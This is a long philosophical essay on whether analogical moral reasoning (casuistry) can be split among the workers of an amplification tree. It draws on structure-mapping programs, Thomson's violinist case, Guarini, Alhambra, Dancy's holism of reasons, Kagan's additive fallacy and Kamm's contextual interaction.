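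Both the descriptions given to the program and the score it produces cause problems. Relations normally have to match exactly, so somebody must first describe "staff will not coax residents at meals" as withholding help. Forbus and colleagues warn that people who write such descriptions by hand can choose the ones that make the program succeed, often without knowing it. The score measures how well two structures fit, not what is at stake. A study that delays residents' afternoon tea to see whether they get hungry has the same structure as Tuskegee, though far less is at stake. Forbus and colleagues leave it to other parts of a system to judge whether an inference is relevant.

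One reported system, MoralDM, uses SME on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a dam will cause 20 species of fish to become extinct, and opening it would save them but wipe out 2 others. MoralDM first uses rules and comparisons with stored cases to check for protected values, which are things people refuse to trade off, such as not causing an extinction by one's own act. If it finds one, it selects inaction, as most people in the experiments did. Otherwise, it selects the option with the better numerical outcome. Its choices matched the majority's more often as its library of cases grew. But the programmers decided the weighing in advance by giving protected values a higher order of magnitude than ordinary costs and benefits.

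### How hard is it to find the best match?

SME's third phase is a shortcut. The first versions of the program tried every consistent way of combining the kernels. This guaranteed the best mapping, but the number of steps could grow factorially with the number of kernels, and ten kernels can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

The difficulty does not come from clumsy programming. If two descriptions have n elements each, the number of possible mappings is the sum, for k from 0 to n, of

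C(n, k)² × k!,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. With six elements a side, according to van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, this comes to 13,327, and with 18 it is greater than the number of seconds since the universe began. Finding the best mapping is also NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can be sure of finding it in every case without the work growing faster than any polynomial in the size of the descriptions.

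Some cases are still easy, and van Rooij and colleagues asked why. Having few objects helps, because the work then grows only polynomially with everything else in the description. The comparison of the solar system with the atom involves two objects on each side, which can be paired, in whole or in part, in 7 ways. A harder example, which compares a composer and an orchestra with a general and an army, has six objects on each side and 13,327 possible pairings. They also proved that it isn't enough to limit each relation to two or three things, about as many as people can hold in mind, or to limit how deeply relations are nested or how often the same relation recurs.

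Moral cases seem to contain many entities and relations. The stories in MoralDM were short and written in simplified English, yet they averaged 16 entities and 31 relations. Two sets of 16 entities can be paired in about six quadrillion ways if entities may be left unpaired. An idealised tree of unlimited size could assign a worker to each of these ways, but nobody could build it. Workers in a real tree could confirm that a proposed mapping is consistent, but they couldn't tell whether a better one exists.

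This is a poor argument against dividing the work, however, because a single casuist who knows the whole case can't examine six quadrillion pairings either. People must be using shortcuts, and a tree can use them too. SME's current method takes a number of steps proportional, at worst, to n² log n, and in more than 5,800 comparisons it usually needed far fewer. This speed comes without a guarantee of finding the best mapping. A casuist using such a method would occasionally fail to see which paradigm a case really resembles, as human casuists also do.

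### When the verdict changes the reasons

People don't always judge the parts of a comparison before they reach a verdict. In experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon had students act as the judge in a libel suit. An investor had posted a warning about a software company on an internet message board, and the company had collapsed. The two sides disagreed about whether the warning was true, whether it had caused the collapse and whether the investor had acted from spite. They also disagreed about whether a message board was more like a newspaper or the telephone network.

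Beforehand, the students had rated similar arguments in unrelated stories, and a student's opinion on one point did little to predict his or her opinion on the others. By the time they gave a verdict, their ratings had shifted. Students who found for the investor now tended to favour his side across the points, including the analogy, and those who found for the company tended to favour the company's. Psychologists call this a coherence shift, and follow-up work found that it began before people had settled on a verdict.

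Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe the theory behind such results, in which influence runs in several directions at once and beliefs settle into a consistent pattern. They compare it with cognitive dissonance, where people's behaviour changes their attitudes as well as the other way round. Holyoak and Derek Powell's 2016 review, *Deontological Coherence*, applied the same idea to everyday moral reasoning.

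A supporter of amplification can cite coherence shifts as a reason to split up a judgment, because isolated workers would be free of them. Whether a message board resembles a newspaper has nothing to do with whether this particular investor was spiteful, so a judge whose view of one alters his view of the other is making a mistake. A worker who is asked only about message boards can't make that mistake. The combined reports would then show how evenly balanced a case is, whereas a single judge might end up believing that nearly every argument favored the same side.

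But some of the drift may be sensible. If the warning was true, the investor is more likely to have meant to protect others, so a judge who becomes convinced of its truth ought to think better of his motives. In Debbie's case, knowing that she had not slept for two days helps a reader understand "Let's get this over with." Isolation blocks these inferences along with the bad ones. The experiments can't show which kind is more common in moral reasoning, because the suit had no correct verdict and the students' earlier ratings were no more certain to be right than their later ones.

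It should be possible to separate the effect of relevant context from bias. A worker could rate an argument alone, then read the rest of the case and rate it again, giving a reason for any change. If the reason is a fact, such as "She had been awake for two days", another worker can check whether it is relevant. The tree could discard the second rating when the reason only repeats the verdict, as in "The doctor was clearly in the wrong". The method would miss some bias, because people aren't always aware of what has moved them. It would help measure what is lost when workers rate arguments in isolation, but it wouldn't save any reading, since the second rating requires the whole case.

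### Fodor and the reach of analogy

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a more general reason to doubt that analogy could be divided. In *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) argued that perception and language depend on specialised systems called modules, but that reasoning does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine marks of a module, including informational encapsulation, which means that the system can't consult most of what the person knows. For example, a stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Analogy was Fodor's clearest example of a process without this limit. A thinker can carry an idea from any subject to any other, including subjects nobody had thought were connected, so no one can tell beforehand which knowledge an analogy will need.

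Workers in a tree are deliberately encapsulated. If Fodor is right, no single worker can be relied on to find a good analogy. The tree might still find one, because different workers can look in different places, and together they may search everything that any of them could open.

Forbus and colleagues model human memory with a program called MAC/FAC, which searches all stored cases without examining each one in detail. The first stage summarizes each case by recording only how often each relation and attribute occurs, then compares that summary with a summary of the new case. This takes little enough computation to do for the whole of memory at once. In the second stage, SME compares up to three of the best candidates with the new case in detail.

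People seem to miss relevant cases because they use a shortcut of this sort. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), a survey of the research, reports findings that people often fail to think of a relevant past case even when they demonstrably remember it, and that the cases they do think of tend to share surface features with the present problem. Other researchers later disputed these findings. A nurse who reads the mealtime plan may think of other studies in nursing homes and never of Tuskegee. A tree has an advantage here because, with only a few thousand settled cases, it could skip the crude stage and give every case a full comparison.

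*The Mind Almost Works That Way* discusses a harder problem that Fodor raised later. He argued that relevance and simplicity are properties of a whole set of beliefs, so they can't be found by examining the beliefs one at a time. The paper replies that natural selection may have equipped a modular mind to make inferences that depend on these properties when working out the means to an end. That might explain how our ancestors chose among ways of getting food, but research ethics is too recent for natural selection to have prepared us for it.

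Bounded search also works best when someone has already collected the material to search. Casuists have collected paradigms, and a tree could go through them all. The ordinary knowledge that a comparison relies on is harder to collect. To see the likeness between the mealtime study and Tuskegee, a worker has to know that people with advanced dementia may stop eating if nobody helps them, and a library of research scandals might not mention that.

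## Does comparing cases secretly rely on a principle?

Tversky's formula, Horty's models and the Structure-Mapping Engine all start from a description whose writer has already decided which facts to include. Some philosophers and lawyers think that this decision always relies on a principle, whether or not anyone notices. If they are right, casuistry is just a way of applying principles, and it offers no new way to defend amplification against the particularist.

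### Why counting likenesses fails

Nelson Goodman's complaint that any two things are alike in countless ways has a stronger version, which is that any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. The argument comes from *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay of 1972 that appeared in French in 2020 as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*. Goodman treats a property as a class of things. Imagine a world containing only the nursing-home study, the Nazi hypothermia experiments and the study of toddlers at mealtimes. The nursing-home study and the hypothermia experiments both belong to two classes, one containing just those two and one containing all three. But the nursing-home study and the toddler study also have two classes in common, and so does the remaining pair. In a world of *n* things, every pair shares

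2ⁿ⁻²

properties. Adding the Tuskegee study raises the number to four, again for every pair.

Most of these properties are silly, like being either the nursing-home study or the toddler study. We could count only the important ones, but Goodman answers that importance changes with who is comparing and why. At an airport, the pilot cares how much a suitcase weighs, while its owner cares where it is going. Or suppose that three glasses hold water, hydrochloric acid, and water colored bright red with vegetable dye. The two clear liquids look most alike, but someone who is thirsty should group the water with the dyed water.

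Goodman also points out that the word "similar" becomes redundant once we name the respect in which things are similar. "These studies are similar in lacking consent" means only that both lack consent. So a casuist has to say in what respect a case resembles a paradigm and why that respect matters morally. *Similarity After Goodman* (2010) argues, partly from Tversky's work, that Goodman's critique does not justify dismissing similarity altogether. This defence of similarity, like that of Medin and colleagues, helps psychologists more than casuists.

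### The case for a hidden principle

Arras charges that casuists who claim to reason without principles believe in "immaculate perception". To group the nursing-home study with the Nazi experiments rather than with other studies of diet, they need "norms, whether implicit or explicit, of moral relevance". This requirement is modest, because a norm that consent matters doesn't determine how much it matters or whether a family's agreement can make up for its absence.

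Other writers think a moral analogy needs a principle strong enough to entail the verdict. An example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 paper on abortion shows what they mean. Kidnappers knock you unconscious, and you wake up connected to a famous violinist whose blood your kidneys are filtering. He will die if you disconnect yourself, and it will take about nine months to find him a kidney. Many people think you may disconnect yourself anyway. If you may, Thomson suggests, a woman may also end a pregnancy that results from rape.

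Guarini (2004), in *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments*, sets out how the philosopher Bruce Waller would analyse this argument:

1. We agree that you may disconnect yourself from the violinist.
2. The most plausible reason for believing this is a principle, which Guarini calls the Force Principle: nobody has to sustain a life that became dependent on them through force.
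3. The Force Principle implies that a woman does not have to sustain a life conceived through rape.
4. Consistency therefore requires us to accept that she does not have to.

The second and third steps entail the fourth, so the violinist matters only because he leads us to the principle. The logician Monroe Beardsley concluded that once we have made the generalisation explicit "we can throw away the rest of the analogy" (quoted in Alhambra 2023, *A Particularist Approach to Arguments by Analogy*).

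The legal scholar Scott Brewer gives cases a larger role. In *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996), he argues that lawyers use examples to discover a rule by abduction, or reasoning to a hypothesis that would explain the examples, and then apply that rule to the new case. He uses *Mills v. Wyman*, a well-known American contract case, to illustrate how lawyers distinguish cases this way. A good Samaritan had cared for a desperately ill man, whose father later promised to repay the expenses and then refused. Earlier judges had written that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise enforceable. Chief Judge Parker agreed that the father had a moral obligation, but noticed that in all the earlier cases the person making the promise had once owed a legally binding debt, which the law had since cancelled, for example through bankruptcy. He concluded that a moral obligation is enough only if there was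 once such a debt, so the father did not have to pay.

Parker discovered the narrower rule by comparing cases, and afterwards he could apply it without going back to them. Brewer admits that the discovery involves "an imaginative and somewhat untamed moment of rational insight". But he holds that, in law, the rule must still entail the result and sort cases in a way that some further rationale can explain and justify.

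In *Bad beginnings* (1996), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander calls analogical reasoning in law "a fantasy" and compares it to a film monster that keeps reviving after a fatal wound. In *Advanced Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, Alexander and Sherwin argue that judges have only two methods, deduction from rules and unconstrained moral, practical and empirical reasoning. They had argued in 2008 that when a judge declares a case to be like a precedent, either a rule identifies the likeness and the judge is deducing, or no rule does and the judge is reporting an intuition. They think there is no third method between deducing a verdict and intuiting one, though casuistry had seemed attractive as such a method.

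### Arguing without the rule

Guarini replies with an imaginary conversation. Jack thinks that abortion is wrong unless the woman's life is in immediate danger. Jill asks about pregnancy from rape, where someone has made a life dependent on the woman by force, and Jack answers that the fetus's right to life outweighs this. Jill then tells him about the violinist. Jack agrees that he may disconnect himself, and after more discussion he changes his mind about abortion after rape and comes to accept the Force Principle. The principle can't have been a premise of the argument that persuaded him, since he rejected it when Jill began.

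Guarini doubts that Jack had been following the principle unconsciously, as speakers follow rules of grammar that they cannot state. We credit people with hidden grammatical rules because their judgments fit the rules, but Jack's first judgment about rape contradicted the Force Principle. Guarini has also seen something similar when teaching Thomson's paper. Some students reject the principle, hear about the violinist and change their minds about rape. Some of these students then accept a principle, while others still will not endorse any. This is a teacher's recollection and not an experiment, but it is good evidence that a comparison can persuade people who have no principle to offer. It does not show that the comparison should persuade them, and Alexander and Sherwin could say that the students have merely swapped one intuition for another.

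A better argument is that analogies can be stronger or weaker, while entailment does not come in degrees. For example, the violinist is conscious and would know everything you did for nine months, and a fetus could not invade a woman's privacy in that way. This difference weakens the comparison somewhat without ruining it. Guarini therefore proposes a looser form of argument, in which we should treat two cases alike in some stated respect because they share certain features. Those features make the conclusion more or less reasonable, and a single important difference can outweigh many similarities.

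He adds an example in which people accept the comparison without agreeing on a verdict. A group of Black women sued General Motors for hiring too few Black women. The court dismissed the case because the statute covered discrimination by race and by sex but did not mention the two combined. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out that white men suing for "reverse discrimination" also rely on a combination of race and sex, and that no court had dismissed their cases on that ground. She concluded that courts should treat both kinds of case alike. Readers who agree with her could still disagree about whether courts should hear all these cases or dismiss them all. A defender of principles could answer that these readers share a weaker principle, that a combination of race and sex should count equally whoever relies on it. They probably do, but this principle adds little to the comparison.

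Alhambra goes further and argues that an analogy compares two arguments rather than two things. When Virginia was about to remove a statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, a neighbour objected to reusing its base, saying it would be like being given a canvas with somebody else's bad painting on it. A stone base and a canvas have little in common. She was comparing how, in each case, the old work counts against building on it. On this view, Thomson's point is that being attached by force supports disconnecting in the same way that being made pregnant by force supports ending the pregnancy.

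Some analogies compare how people weigh reasons. In 1990 the columnist William Safire argued that negotiating with Saddam Hussein would save his hostages but endanger far more people later, as negotiating with Hitler had in 1938. Alhambra thinks a general principle is least plausible here, because the strength of a reason depends so much on circumstances. The violinist case seems to belong here too, since your freedom has to outweigh his life.

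Alhambra tests an analogy by looking for two kinds of counterargument. A rebuttal shows that the reason does not support the conclusion in one of the two cases, and a refutation gives a stronger reason against the conclusion. If neither turns up, the analogy stands for now, and anyone who wants a principle can then extract one as a by-product. This is roughly what happened when American campaigners in the 1970s argued that the law should treat forced sex within marriage as rape. Their opponents proposed differences, such as that a wife had consented by marrying, and the campaigners answered them. The campaigners could hardly have used as a premise the rule that marriage makes no difference, because that rule was in dispute.

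Some legal scholars also defend analogy, but they differ on how much it relies on principles. Cass Sunstein accepted in 1993 that comparing cases involves principles, but only low-level ones. People can agree that an employer should not read a worker's private letters without agreeing on why privacy matters. He calls such agreements incompletely theorised, and the description fits the commissioners who agreed about research on children but disagreed about the reasons. Sunstein thus defends casuistry against grand theory, but his version still relies on principles. Lloyd Weinreb's 2005 book treats analogy as an ability that people have and that legal training sharpens. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) describes his view as being that comparing examples neither presupposes nor states a general rule.

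### Who has the better of it?

The best argument against the view that comparing cases relies on a hidden principle is that the principle has to come from somewhere. Waller and Brewer say that people find principles by thinking about cases. Alhambra asks why the violinist case can't support a verdict about pregnancy directly if it can support the Force Principle without help from a further principle. Alexander and Sherwin can reply that the principles come from unconstrained moral reasoning. But that reasoning presumably includes thinking about cases like the violinist, so part of this dispute is about terminology.

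Goodman's argument about colours gives another reason for doubt. If one disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red, each pair shares a colour, but no colour is on all three. Moral cases can follow the same pattern. One study deceives its subjects and causes them pain, a second deceives them and withholds treatment, and a third withholds treatment and causes pain. Each study shares a serious wrong with each of the others, and a casuist could easily reason from one to another, but the three have no single wrong in common on which to base a principle.

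Smith (2002) argues in *Analogy in moral deliberation* that one kind of particularism cannot account for how we use analogies and imaginary cases in ethics. One reason to think so is that if a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, it is unclear why a judgment about a violinist should tell us anything about a pregnancy.

The philosopher Trudy Govier takes a middle position that seems right. Anyone who argues from the violinist to the pregnancy is committed to some universal claim being true, because treating the cases alike for no general reason would be arbitrary. But they often don't know what the claim is, and they can still test the argument by looking for relevant differences between the cases. So a person can be committed to the existence of a principle without relying on one. This matters a lot for amplification, because nobody can put an unknown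 principle in a worker's brief.

### How comparison creates pressure to state a norm

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar use the term "moral consistency reasoning" for how people reason when they have cases but not yet a principle. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo 2019) retells their main example. A family in occupied Norway is nursing Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter who collapsed at their door. The Nazis will murder the whole family if they find him, and the mother reluctantly decides to hand him over. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in hiding. The thought of anyone giving up Marius repels her. She can find no morally relevant difference between him and Jan, so she decides to protect Jan.

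Her two judgments were about different people, so they did not contradict each other. Campbell and Kumar call them practically inconsistent, because they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. People feel this inconsistency as discomfort. To remove it, they can revise the judgment they find harder to defend, or suggest a difference between the cases and test it.

Peter Singer's argument about famine shows how people can test a proposed difference between two cases. Most people think that you must rescue a child drowning in a pond even if it ruins your new suit, yet many also think that you may buy luxuries instead of feeding a starving child abroad. Someone might defend both judgments by pointing out that plenty of other people could feed the starving child. Singer then imagines idle bystanders at the pond. Your duty to the drowning child seems unaffected, so the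 suggested difference doesn't justify judging the cases differently. Nobody began with a principle about bystanders, but testing the difference meant stating a general claim about them, which is how comparing cases leads people towards norms.

Paulo thinks moral reasoning should go beyond consistency reasoning, which can show the mother that her judgments clash but gives little direct help with a new problem that arises on its own. Nor does it help Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, since both options were good and neither judgment was a mistake. In Paulo's version of casuistry, people therefore write down a tentative rule after each case. From Jan's case, he suggests the rule that you may put your family at risk when this is the only way to fulfil a duty to help someone in unprovoked danger and your family has a considerable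 chance of surviving.

Judges in later cases apply the rule or narrow it. Paulo takes two requirements for narrowing from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The narrower rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the original decision. Parker's rule in *Mills v. Wyman* meets both, because under it the bankrupts who had promised to repay their old debts would still have to pay.

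This compromise is attractive, but it does not refute Arras's point. Paulo notes that the case looks different under the maxim "help those who are in danger" than under "protect your family", which might have justified giving Jan up. He accepts that a casuist needs some idea of what is morally relevant even to describe the case.

### From the violinist to the pregnancy

Most of these writers did not discuss Thomson's example, but their accounts imply different views of what justifies her in drawing a conclusion about pregnancy from the violinist case.

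| Account | What licenses the step |
|---|---|
| Waller | The Force Principle, which covers both cases |
| Brewer | A rule discovered through the violinist, with a rationale that justifies it |
| Alexander and Sherwin | A rule if there is one, and otherwise moral reasoning or intuition to which the analogy adds nothing |
| Sunstein | A low-level principle that people with different moral theories can accept |
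| Weinreb | A trained ability to see the likeness |
| Guarini | The shared features, if the differences don't outweigh them |
| Alhambra | The parallel between the two arguments, if nobody finds a relevant difference |
| Campbell and Kumar | The inconsistency of judging the cases differently when no relevant difference can be found |
| Paulo | A tentative rule that later cases may narrow |

Accounts that rely on a rule have trouble with some new cases. Suppose a gunman leaves a stranger's baby in your snowbound cabin, and it will starve unless you feed it until the road opens. The baby came to depend on you through force, so the Force Principle implies that you may let it starve. Almost everyone would disagree. We could limit the principle to people who depend on the use of your body. But suppose the violinist needs your kidneys for only ten minutes. Many people would think that you should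 stay connected, so the principle also needs a clause about how large the burden on you is.

The revised principle still covers pregnancy after rape, which involves the woman's body and lasts for months. Waller would see the revisions as progress towards the right principle, since he expects people to adjust principles and cases to each other. A particularist would point out that a judgment about a case prompted each revision, and would expect further exceptions. Our confidence that you may disconnect yourself from the original violinist did not depend on finding the right wording for the principle.

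### What a worker would need to know

If the step does require a principle, the work is easy to divide among workers. One worker receives the revised Force Principle and finds out whether the dependence began through force, another finds out how long it will last, and a simple deduction combines their answers. This passes both the brief test and the combination test. Checking the principle is also easy to divide, since a supervisor could give each of a hundred workers the principle and one settled case, and ask whether it produces the right verdict. A single clear failure, such as the baby in the cabin, is enough to show that the principle needs revising. The revision is harder to divide, because somebody has to think of the missing clause. And since this tree applies principles, the particularist will object to it just as she objects to principlism.

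Without a principle, a worker has to judge relevance directly. In Guarini's form of argument, the only difficult question is whether we should treat the two cases alike in a given respect. If a worker answers yes, and the verdict on the paradigm is settled, the new verdict follows by deduction. Combining the answers is easy only because one worker has already weighed the cases against each other, and that worker needs to see both cases and all of their differences.

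Alhambra's test is easier to divide among workers. Some could search for differences between the violinist and the pregnancy, and others could each judge whether one difference matters. One successful rebuttal defeats the argument, so nobody has to weigh the rebuttals against one another. Refutations are harder to divide, because a worker must compare the new reason with the old ones and decide which is stronger. Several differences may also be too small to matter individually but together defeat the analogy, and workers who each see only one difference would dismiss them all.

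People who compare cases by searching for a relevant difference need the most information, since any fact about either case might turn out to be that difference. This is easy with the violinist, because Thomson invented him and everything about him fits in a paragraph. The nursing-home study has a long research plan, and the fact that matters most is on page 31. An invented example therefore makes comparison without principles look much easier than it would be on a hospital ward.

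Expertise could make up for some of this. Schauer and Spellman argue that people do begin an analogy by perceiving a similarity, but that what they perceive depends on their knowledge, training and experience. A research ethicist who already knows to ask about help with meals can work from a shorter brief. However, amplification is supposed to build a strong reasoner out of weaker ones, and a tree that works only if every worker is already a good casuist hasn't decomposed the judgment, only the facts of the case.

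Consistency reasoning is particularly hard to divide among the workers in a tree. If one worker would surrender Jan and another would protect Marius, they may simply disagree, and neither has a reason to reconsider. An inconsistency appears only if the same worker judges both cases. Even then, the result depends on who the worker is. Marius's mother could have answered that a family in Oslo should give Marius up too, but a worker who had never met him would find that much easier to say.

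## Does the importance of a similarity depend on the rest of the case?

Nothing in the dispute over the violinist proves that people need a principle to compare two cases. A supporter of amplification could therefore put this argument to the particularist:

1. Particularists object to methods of moral judgment that depend on principles.
2. People can compare an instant case with a paradigm without using a principle.
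3. A tree of workers can carry out the comparison in small pieces.
4. So particularists have no objection to the way the tree reaches its verdicts.

The argument overlooks why particularists object to principles. Jonathan Dancy, in books published in 1993 and 2004, rejects them because he accepts the holism of reasons, the view that a feature can count for a judgment in one case and against it in another. A tree that never mentions a principle still relies on features. One worker in the nursing-home tree reads that the families have agreed and reports whether this is a reason to treat the study like the study of toddlers. If Dancy is right, the worker may not be able to answer from that sentence alone, with or without principles.

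### Reasons, enablers and disablers

Ben promised to drive his neighbour to a job interview, and the promise is a reason to drive her. Nobody forced him to make it. Dancy calls a fact like this an enabler, because it allows something else to be a reason without being a reason itself. If the neighbour had got the promise by threatening to poison Ben's dog, the threat would be a disabler, and the promise would give him no reason to drive her.

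Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. If Ben stops to help an injured cyclist, his promise still counts, and he owes his neighbour an apology and perhaps a taxi fare, but he owes nothing to someone who threatened his dog. Other facts make a reason stronger or weaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these intensifiers and attenuators. If the neighbour had no other way to reach the interview, that fact would be an intensifier.

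Suppose the manager of the nursing home has written to the families, warning that residents who don't take part may lose their beds, and the families agree. One worker checks the consent forms and truthfully reports a similarity to the toddler study, where the parents also agreed. Another reads the manager's letter and truthfully reports a difference, that these families were under pressure. The pressure means the families' consent shouldn't count, but neither report includes this, so whoever combines them may weigh the consent against the pressure as if it still counted in the study's favor.

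Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, would avoid this by building the conditions into the reason. The reason would then be that the families cared about the residents, understood the study, were free to refuse and agreed to it. This fuller reason might count the same way in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that reasons this detailed would seldom recur. That would be a particular problem for casuists, who need a new case to share reasons with an old one. Building in the conditions also makes the worker's brief longer, since every condition is now part of the question.

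### What a matched pair can show

Workers in a tree might test a feature by changing one fact and seeing whether the verdict changes, instead of giving their opinion of the feature. The philosopher James Rachels used this method in 1975 in a famous pair of cases. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom planning to drown his own cousin for the same reason, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water, and watches him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, even though Smith kills and Jones only lets the boy die. Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and used this to argue against the common view that it is worse for a doctor to kill a dying patient than to let the patient die.

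Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, challenged this kind of argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Kagan thinks Rachels assumes that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This would follow if the moral status of an act were a sum. Let xᵢ be 1 if a case has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the feature's weight. The status of the act would be

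V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Adding feature 1 would then change V by w₁ in every case. But Kagan asks why the function should be addition and not, say, multiplication. If the first two features interact, V has a further term, w₁₂x₁x₂, and adding feature 1 changes V by

w₁ + w₁₂x₂.

With w₁ = −1 and w₁₂ = 2, feature 1 makes an act worse by one point when feature 2 is absent and better by one point when it is present. A test on a single pair of cases would show only one of these effects.

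Kagan also points out that killing can seem far worse in another matched pair. For example, one doctor lets a patient die to save five others, and another kills a patient to save five others. If one pair could settle the general question, Rachels's pair would prove that killing is no worse than letting die, and this pair would prove that it is worse.

Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, defends Rachels. Anyone can object that a result might not apply elsewhere, and both of Rachels's cases take place in bathrooms, yet nobody thinks his conclusion holds only there. Norcross therefore asks critics to explain why a factor would matter in one setting and not in another. This is fair in a debate, because a critic who knows about euthanasia can try to answer. If a tree stored Rachels's result and passed it to a worker on a hospital case, nobody would be in a position to try. The worker couldn't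 tell whether the new case differed only in something irrelevant, such as the room, or in something that might matter, such as whether the motive was mercy or malice.

### Can addition be rescued?

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that the fallacy comes from adding parts that overlap. He discusses Kant's view that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy but for a vicious person to be unhappy. No fixed value for happiness fits this view. But "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, because both contain the weaker claim that she is virtuous or happy, and adding their values counts that claim twice. Brown instead divides the case into parts that do not overlap. The smallest parts are statements that each rule out one combination of character and happiness. The values below are invented.

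| Combination | Value of the combination | Value of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 3 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 1 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 0 | 1 |
| Vicious and happy | −1 | 2 |

Saying that someone is virtuous and happy rules out the other three combinations. The values of ruling them out are 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The other rows work the same way, so even Kant's view is additive if we choose the right parts.

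This does not help a decomposition tree. Each number in the last column is the sum of the middle column divided by three, minus the value of the combination in question. Someone must therefore evaluate every whole combination before telling any worker what a part is worth. Ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 such parts, as many as there are possible cases. Brown himself concludes that this kind of additivity places almost no constraint on the value of wholes.

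In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the bolder view that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features, starting from those that have value in their own right. Freedom from pain might be one. If he is right, each worker could value one such feature without knowing about the others. But a signed consent form is valuable mostly because of what it protects, so someone who knows a lot about the case would first have to translate it into features that have value in their own right.

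### Kamm and the two transplants

The philosopher Frances Kamm writes, in a line Norcross quotes, that "a property can behave differently in one context than in another." She calls this the Principle of Contextual Interaction, and Brand-Ballard's review of her book *Intricate Ethics* credits her with pioneering it. Other factors sometimes cancel a property's influence, but Kamm also means that the property itself may make a difference in one matched pair of cases and none in another.

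*Frances Kamm*, an interview by Voorhoeve (2009), contains a good example. One organ could save either a janitor or a doctor, and the doctor would go on to save five other people. Kamm thinks the doctor should not have priority. In another case, she has several organs. One could save either A or B, both nearby, and the rest could save five people across a river that she is too weak to cross. After the transplant, B would be strong enough to take them the organs, but A would not. Here Kamm thinks she may choose B. In both cases, saving one particular patient leads to five more lives saved. She explains that B helps to distribute the resource she has to give, whereas the doctor is useful to people who need something else.

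A worker told only that "this patient, if saved, will save five others" can't tell whether that should count. If Kamm's explanation is correct, the worker needs just one more fact, which is how the patient will save them. So this interaction is easy to include in a brief once someone knows about it, but Kamm noticed it only by inventing the second case and comparing it with the first.

Kamm's own method requires far more detail than a short brief provides. To judge a case, she told Voorhoeve, "you really have to situate yourself in the case", down to whether a side-track loops back towards the people on the main line. One drawback is that other people may not share such detailed judgments. According to Brand-Ballard, Kamm thinks it permissible to drive five dying people to hospital if vibrations from the road topple rocks onto a bystander, but not if the road is made of loose rocks and the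 drive dislodges them with the same result. Norcross has tried many of her cases on students, colleagues and family, and on some that are crucial to her argument he has found nobody who agrees with her. Some apparent interactions may therefore be quirks of one person's judgment, in which case a tree loses nothing by leaving them out.

### What particularists learn from other cases

Holism seems to leave little reason to consult a paradigm, and Dancy warns against "looking away" from the case at hand. Bad casuists reason like the person he describes, who insists on a plainly unjust decision because he made a similar one before.

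But Dancy also thinks that other cases, real or imaginary, can inform a judgment, and that two people who disagree can make progress by comparing the present case with others that partly resemble it. A past case reminds us how important a feature can be, though the feature may not be as important in the present case. This gives particularists an answer about the violinist. His case shows that being attached to someone by force can matter a great deal, so anyone thinking about pregnancy after rape should ask whether it matters there too.

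A tree can use paradigms in this way. The Tuskegee study would give workers a question to ask about any new proposal, "Will anyone go without care because of this study?" Different workers could collect such questions from different paradigms without judging the new case. But on Dancy's view the verdict on Tuskegee gives only a reason to examine the new case, so the tree would lose what Jonsen called kinetics, in which certainty passes from a paradigm to similar cases.

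Dancy is much less encouraging about combining the answers. Benedict Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, discusses Dancy's example of two architects who have each designed a house and a block of flats. To decide whether the houses are more alike than the flats, we need to know what the four buildings are like, but Dancy thinks a complete list of their similarities and differences would not be enough, because some similarities are more telling than others. Deciding which are most telling takes judgment, "for which there is no method". If moral comparison works like this, perfect reports from every worker would still leave the hardest task, which is judging how much each similarity matters.

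Smith worries about the opposite danger, that particularists can only look at the present case and hope to see the answer. He argues that nobody could recognise a reason that way without abilities learned from other situations, so comparing cases is part of thinking about reasons as well as a way to settle disagreements. He also considers the philosopher Gareth Evans's suggestion that a claim of likeness is a real judgment only if the speaker is prepared to withdraw it when nobody else can be brought to see the likeness. Workers could check one another's claims in this way, but only if several of them saw the same two cases in enough detail to disagree about them.

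### Guarini's networks

Guarini defended the violinist argument against those who find a hidden principle in it, but in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) he questions whether Dancy's version of particularism can explain why similarity comes in degrees. Analogies compare cases along several dimensions at once, and Guarini treats contributory standards as attempts to state those dimensions. A contributory standard specifies whether a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict, for example "that an act deceives someone counts against it". He is interested in surveyable standards, meaning those limited in length and complexity.

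Dancy could reply that a dimension may be useful for comparing one pair of cases and useless for the next. That is reasonable for a single comparison, but it is harder to maintain for a tree that ranks a dozen paradigms by how close they are to the new case. The ranking makes sense only if the same dimensions apply to all of them.

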